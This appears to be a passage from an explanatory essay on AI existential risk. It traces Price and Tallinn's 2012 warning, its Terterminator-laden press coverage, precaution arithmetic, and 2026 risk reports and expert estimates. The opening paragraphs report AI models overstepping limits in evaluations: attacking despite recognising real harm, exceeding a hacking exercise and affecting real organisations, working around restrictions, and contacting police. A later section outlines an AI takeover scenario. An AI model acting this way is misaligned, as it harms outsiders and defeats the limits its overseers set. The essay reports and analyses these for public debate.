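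Anthropic found that the models never strayed from the exercise or tried to hide what they had done. In some cases they tried to stop. But when researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Claude Mythos 5, one of the company's most advanced models, still attacked, while acknowledging that real harm had become more likely. That is uncomfortably close to Price's factory, because the model had a task and the interests of outsiders were not enough to stop it.

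The UK AI Security Institute saw similar behaviour when it gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. The model was running without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its general-release models, so this rate doesn't show how often such behaviour would occur in ordinary use.

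On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) added milder cases, some on US government websites, in which Claude had worked around restrictions or submitted a form when it should not have. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) describes one of these cases, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 told a police department that it recalled seeing someone who matched a description in a homicide case. Anthropic judged that these actions had minimal impact and restricted some of its models' internet access during testing.

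These models continued with tasks people had given them, past limits people had set. None was gathering resources for itself or trying to avoid being shut down. Their behavior supports the worry about indifference much more than the worry about survival.

Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models as low, up from "very low" in its previous assessment, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A main claim of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that severe, pervasive misalignment unknown to the company is "very unlikely". The claim rests on four arguments, each concluding only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they could justify the stronger wording, but only if they don't all share a blind spot.

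Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the company's case that the risk was low, on behalf of METR, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to safeguards or training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review was light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing.

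A risk that is low because models are weak will not stay low as they improve. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. METR agreed, however, that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

The International AI Safety Report reached a similar conclusion in February. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU nominated its advisers. The report counts a case as loss of control only if regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Its experts saw early signs of the necessary capabilities, but not at a level that would allow this to happen, and they disagreed widely about whether it ever would. Their evidence came from older models, which often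 lost track of long tasks, so the finding is less reassuring at the end of 2026 than in February. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that control could also be lost because people deliberately release highly autonomous systems.

### Machines that no longer need people

In April 2026 Tallinn gave Manifold a version of the warning that hardly mentioned values. He mainly argued that AI may eventually stop needing people. What he calls a self-sustaining AI could build its own infrastructure and improve itself without human help, and might find people too slow to be useful. He added that humans had been very unfortunate for the many species they had driven extinct.

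Tallinn was reluctant to describe exactly how this would happen, because every added detail makes a scenario less likely. He offered one scenario as easy to understand, in which the economy gradually turns from serving people to serving AI. Companies replace people wherever human workers slow things down. Robots build the data centres and later guard them, until people can no longer stop new ones from being built. Tallinn does not expect AI to keep trading with people after that, since people don't trade with ants or rabbits.

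In 2012, Price and Tallinn warned of an intelligence explosion that would produce machines indifferent to people. In Tallinn's later version, the danger comes from companies in a "cutthroat" race, each with a reason to remove people from one more job, and it doesn't require a sudden leap in intelligence. This version supplies some of the economic detail that Bareis and colleagues found missing. In it, a company run entirely by AI also escapes the checks on an ordinary corporation, because it has no staff who can walk out and may eventually need no customers.

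Tallinn's argument still depends on the older claim that AI would be indifferent to people. An AI that could manage without people might still look after them, as people look after pets they have no use for. His comparison with extinct species assumes that it wouldn't. There is no reliable way yet to read a model's values, though, and his version is easier to check because anyone can find out how many people it takes to build and run a data centre.

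## The press reception and the case for taking an uncertain risk seriously

Price told reporters in November 2012 that the machines he worried about would be "not malicious", but many of the reporters illustrated his warning with the Terminator, a film robot that hunts people. The BBC ran a picture of the Terminator under the headline "Risk of robot uprising wiping out human race to be studied", and explained Skynet, the computer system that turns on humanity in the same films. It also reported that the scientists thought it "dangerous" to dismiss concerns about a robot uprising. In Hui's report for AP, Price doesn't mention an uprising, but says that "dismissing the concerns is dangerous" because nobody knows how serious the risks are or when they might arrive.

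Other outlets were more playful. Legge's article for The Independent, *Will machines kill mankind?* (2012), mentioned HAL, the murderous computer in Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey*. TNW's *Cambridge University announces research centre to study the risk of robots* (2012) introduced the plan with "believe it or not" and added "Terminator style". Hill, a Canadian newspaper columnist, wrote in *Robot uprising to be studied* that three of the centre's four topics were perfectly reasonable and the other was "batshit crazy". If the machines attacked, he proposed to make their heads explode with a paradox, as Captain Kirk does in Star Trek.

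Google News listed 119 sources for the story within about two days, according to the Less Wrong post *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge makes headlines*. One reader checked the 16 stories linked there and found that eight had a picture from the Terminator films and 11 mentioned the films in the text. Only New Scientist avoided Terminator pictures, HAL and Arnold Schwarzenegger altogether. The founders had wanted publicity, and the Future of Humanity Institute's project manager said in the same discussion that the coverage resulted from a deliberate "media splash".

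### One wire report, many stories

Much of the coverage came from a single report. Every quotation in Legge's article also appears in Hui's, and both misspell Tallinn's first name as "Jann". io9 quoted the AP text and wondered whether anyone would take Price seriously. The BBC used the same quotations, and TNW and Hill worked from the BBC's version. The Register and ITPro's *Cambridge University boffins to combat rise of the machines* drew on the university's press release instead, but their tone was no more sober.

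Hui, Legge, the BBC and TNW did not mention the August essay. Palmer (2012), in *Man Vs. Machine*, opened with a Terminator joke, then quoted the essay at length on programming, indifference and the need for research. Hill noticed that the centre's website linked to an article about computers taking over the world, almost certainly the essay, but he didn't discuss it. The Hooded Utilitarian's mocking open letter, *The Terminator Time Travels to Cambridge University to Study Nietzsche*, quoted the essay's plea to stop treating intelligent machines as science fiction.

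So most readers got the forecast and the danger without the reasoning that connected them, though the BBC reported one piece of it. It quoted a statement on the centre's website that the difficulty of assessing the risks "in itself seems a cause for concern, given how much is at stake".

Anders Sandberg, whose work on brain emulation the essay had cited, collected the headlines in the Uehiro Centre's *Terminator studies and the silliness heuristic*. He argued that people dismiss an idea as silly because of how it sounds or who else believes it, before they ask whether it is true. Journalists choose the Terminator because everyone recognises it, then copy one another, and each copy distorts the story further. Price had anticipated this problem in the University of Cambridge's press release, where he called it "an additional danger" if the subject's reputation kept it outside serious investigation.

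Eyal Dechter gave a more considered reply in *Is AI scary?* (Dechter 2013), a post on a Princeton computer science blog. He had spent many months trying to create an AI algorithm and was "not remotely worried". He thought this experience made his doubts about AI informed, but chose not to set out his reasons. Someone in his position knew very well how limited the algorithms of 2013 were. That knowledge is good evidence about the following few years but much weaker evidence about a period running to 2200, and Price was asking only whether people should study the danger in the meantime.

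### The parcel that is probably harmless

Price and Tallinn answered all this by comparing the risk from AI to a suspicious package. It is worth sending a robot to check the package because the expense is much smaller than the damage from a bomb that nobody was ready for.

The reasoning is that a precaution is worth taking if the expected loss it prevents, *p* × *r* × *L*, is greater than its cost, *C*. Here *p* is the probability of a disaster, *r* is the share of the risk that the precaution removes, and *L* is the loss if the disaster happens.

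Suppose one suspicious parcel in 10,000 is a bomb, a bomb would kill the officer who opened it, and the police would spend $10 million to save an officer's life. Opening a parcel by hand then has an expected cost of $1,000. If a robot costs $500 to send and removes all the danger, the police should send it, even though 9,999 trips out of 10,000 will be unnecessary. If only one parcel in 100,000 were a bomb, the expected cost would be $100 and the robot would be a waste of money. The break-even point is one bomb in 20,000 parcels.

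With AI, the possible loss is about eight billion lives, so a far smaller probability can justify far more spending. In April 2026 Tallinn told Manifold that the world probably spent less than $1 billion a year on AI safety research. At $10 million a life, $1 billion of research that removed one hundredth of the risk would be worth the money if the probability of catastrophe were above roughly 1 in 800,000. But if the research removed none of the risk, it would be worthless however terrible the catastrophe. The argument therefore depends on having some reason to think that research would help, and in 2012 Price and Tallinn could say only that there "may well be things we can do now".

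Price reported in January 2013 that Tallinn preferred to compare caution about AI to wearing a seat belt. Wearing one makes sense even when an accident is unlikely, and though seat belts occasionally make an injury worse.

### "Big bang, low bar"

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) turned the argument into a general rule, the low-bar principle: the worse a possible failure is, the lower the probability at which people must take it seriously. He wanted a slogan as familiar as "correlation is not causation", so that people could hold scientists and journalists to it.

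Price was replying to a June 2023 Nature editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. In July, he and Matthew Connelly, then CSER's director, had already called it "inappropriate and irresponsible" for such an influential journal to dismiss the risks as "fearmongering narratives" (*Nature and the Machines*, Price and Connelly, 2023). By October Price was calling such dismissals "little short of reckless", though he allowed that Nature's editors might have missed the principle.

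His main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. After a freezing night, the elastic seals in its booster rockets failed. Engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied the seals, had argued for hours against launching, but their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA. NASA's management told the official inquiry that it aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000. The physicist Richard Feynman asked NASA's engineers, who put the risk at about 1 in 100.

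Price concedes that the comparison is imperfect. The Thiokol engineers had designed the part they were worried about, while AGI was "not launching tomorrow". They also had data on how the seals behaved, and nobody has comparable data on machines that don't exist yet. The advice to listen to experts still applies to AI, especially when their warning is unwelcome.

Price uses commercial aviation to estimate an acceptable level of risk. He assumes about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, or about one accident per 12 million flights, which he rounds to 1 in 10 million. He calls that a "very crude upper bound" on the risk people should accept from AI that threatens the species.

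The figure of 1 in 10 million is hard to apply because it is a rate per flight, and nobody has said what counts as a flight for AI. It could be the release of one model or a whole century of development. Price also moves from the level of risk that would be acceptable to the level at which people should start taking the risk seriously. These are different thresholds, because a risk can be large enough to investigate without being large enough to forbid the activity. The figure is defensible as a threshold for paying attention. Price does not ask for it to be a condition for going ahead, which would stop the development of advanced AI altogether, since nobody can show that the risk is that low.

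### Unknown odds

Price and Tallinn admitted in The Conversation that nobody has records for AI comparable to police records of how many suspicious packages turned out to be bombs.

Price and Tallinn treated this uncertainty as a further reason for caution, and they were partly right. Someone who can't decide whether a risk is 1 in 100 or 1 in a million, and gives the two figures equal weight, should act as though it were about 1 in 200, because the higher figure dominates the average. But there must be some reason beyond ignorance to include the higher figure, or people would have to take every unexplored danger seriously.

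Sandberg illustrates the difficulty with an asteroid and a demon. Most people would pay astronomers to resolve a disagreement about whether an asteroid would hit the Earth, but hardly anyone would pay to investigate whether demonologists might summon something that destroys humanity. A demon that killed everyone would be just as bad as an asteroid that did, so the size of the loss can't explain the difference.

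One response is to ignore any risk below a certain size. A commenter on Sandberg's post suggests a cutoff of 1 in 7 billion a year, because a smaller risk would kill fewer than one person a year on average, even if the event killed everyone. The commenter admits that anyone who also counts future generations, as Bostrom does, may have to consider "absurdly small probabilities". People are also not reliable enough to establish odds this low. An argument that is 99.9 percent certain has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, so showing that a risk is this small would take three or four independent arguments of that quality.

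Price relies on expert opinion to explain why the risk from AI deserves attention and a risk from demons does not. Leading AI researchers, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley, have warned about AI, while no comparable group has warned about demons. This is a good answer, but it means that his case depends heavily on expert judgement, and less on the low-bar principle than its slogan suggests. Price also acknowledges that there are "major figures on both sides". He argues that those who dismiss the risk carry the heavier burden of proof because the consequences would be far worse if they were wrong, much as a criminal court demands more of the prosecution.

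### What the worry costs

The formula also requires a value for *C*, and Nature's editors argued that talk of doomsday does harm that counts towards it, in two ways. They said the idea of all-powerful AI encourages countries to race for it, which attracts investment to technology companies and weakens the case for regulating them. They also said it lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. Brent Mittelstadt and Sandra Wachter had made a related argument in May 2023 in the Oxford Internet Institute's *No need to wait for the future*, writing that a focus on "long-term imagined risks" does a disservice to people whom AI is already harming. Agar and Vilaça (2025), in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, apply the idea of a "pool of worry" to superintelligence. If people can only worry so much, a spectacular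 threat can leave them less worried about duller ones.

Price replies that people can care about both kinds of risk, and that AI regulators will have to deal with both anyway. Decisions made now may also limit what people can do later. He accepts that time and money are finite, but takes this as a reason for the two groups to work together.

His co-founder, Tallinn, has been less even-handed. According to Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?*, he told a dinner companion at a conference, "I am not interested in near-term risks". He regarded more widely accepted dangers, such as climate change, as "gateway drugs" that might lead people to worry about AI. In April 2026 he told Manifold that other problems with AI also need attention, but that solving them would not save anyone from the biggest one.

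The objection that concern about future AI draws resources away from present harms is weak when the resource is money. By Tallinn's figures, the world spends more than a thousand times as much on building AI as on making it safe, so safety research could get much more funding without taking any from people who study present harms. The objection is stronger for public attention and lawmakers' time, which are harder to increase.

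Price never properly answers Nature's point about racing. He treats it as an attack on scientists' motives, but a sincere warning could still speed up the race. Tallinn gave some evidence for this when he told Manifold that company leaders who acknowledge the danger find it easier to recruit talented staff, who see them as more legitimate. If so, warnings about AI can help companies build it.

### Research or a halt

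Comparing probability and cost strongly favours research, because research costs little, but it gives much less guidance on whether to halt development. Price and Connelly point out that emergency departments give heart tests to many healthy people with mild chest pain, because sending home one person with a dangerous heart condition is worse than doing many unnecessary tests. Halting development would be more like operating on everyone with chest pain, which emergency departments do not do.

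A halt would mean giving up whatever good the AI would have done, and it would reduce the risk only if enough countries and companies complied, so someone could fully accept the low-bar principle and still oppose a halt. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argued that industry leaders who had just signed a public statement about the danger should "immediately shut down their data centres" if they believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might wipe everyone out. Tallinn says companies carry on because one company cannot slow the race by dropping out. He has gone further than the August essay did, and his Future of Life Institute called in 2023 for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful systems.

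### The founders' own odds

People in the field call their personal estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe their p(doom). Tallinn came close to giving one in the Copenhagen taxi in 2011, when he said he was as likely to die in an AI accident as from heart disease or cancer. Each of those diseases causes very roughly a fifth of deaths in the United States, so his remark implies a probability of about 20 percent, or nearer 40 if he meant both diseases together. But he was talking about his own death, and an AI accident could kill him without ending humanity.

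The Register told readers in its headline, as Sandberg quotes it, that they were more likely to die from robots than from cancer. It left out Price's qualification in the press release that Tallinn felt this way "in his pessimistic moments". Price was less pessimistic in 2013, and his later guess for the century was between zero and 10 percent.

By 2026 Tallinn avoided giving a figure for the risk because he feared that predicting doom might help bring it about. When Manifold pressed him, he said that if he stopped dealing with AI risk completely and spent his time dancing, people would be "80% doomed or something". This estimate assumes that he stops working on the risk. He declined to give one for the case in which he continues, although the two could differ greatly only if his own work had a very large effect.

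### September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". His post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then publicly backed him. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10 percent and said the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under control. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that he also called the risk from current models low.

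This time the coverage was sober. CBS News put the estimate in its headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). The BBC, which had shown its readers a Terminator in 2012, began by saying plainly who Hubinger was and what he believed, in the passage quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026). According to Ma's *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (2026), the AI pioneer and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton addressed a briefing for US senators at the Capitol a week later.

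The change owed a lot to the fact that the 2026 warning came from people who were building the machines, whereas in 2012 a philosopher was describing machines that nobody knew how to build. Critics no longer called the idea silly, but some accused Anthropic of "fear marketing" weeks before a stock-market listing that could value it at $2 trillion. Nature had made a similar complaint three years earlier.

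The estimates in circulation that autumn were not all of the same thing.

| Who, when and where | Estimate | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, 2025, in Axios | 25 percent | Things going "really, really badly" |
| Musk, in Axios | As high as 20 percent | Catastrophe from AI |
| Hubinger, September 2026, in Axios | Over 10 percent | Human extinction within ten years |
| Hinton, in Axios | 10 to 20 percent | Human extinction caused by AI |

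On 9 September, Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that a 10 percent risk seemed not unreasonable but that nobody really knew how to make a sensible estimate, according to 凤凰网's *"AI教父"辛顿* (2026). He also thought it would be foolish to say 1 percent. That is hard to reconcile with his remark about estimates, because if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody is in a good position to rule out 1 percent.

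Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, complained that Hinton's number rested on neither science nor research. Hinton answered in October that he was trying to convey that something extremely serious could really happen, not making a prediction, as 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026) reported. He added that nobody would get into a car after hearing that it had a 10 percent chance of overturning. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) objected that the public takes "10%" from a senior scientist as an expert estimate, although nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one.

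A model by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne makes the guesswork easier to inspect. Vredenburgh (2025) explains in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* that they start by assuming powerful AI will destroy humanity, then consider four kinds of story in which it doesn't. If each story has a 50 percent chance of failing, given that the ones before it have failed, the chance that all four fail is about 6 percent. If each has an 80 percent chance of failing, it is about 41 percent. Two people can therefore differ moderately about each story and end up far apart on p(doom), with no data to settle who is right.

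Gold's objection is a strong reason not to quote such numbers as measurements, but it does much less to weaken Price and Tallinn's 2012 argument, because the case for research would be almost as strong if the risk were 1 percent as if it were 10. The difference matters much more to anyone deciding whether to halt development, because halting and continuing both have large downsides.
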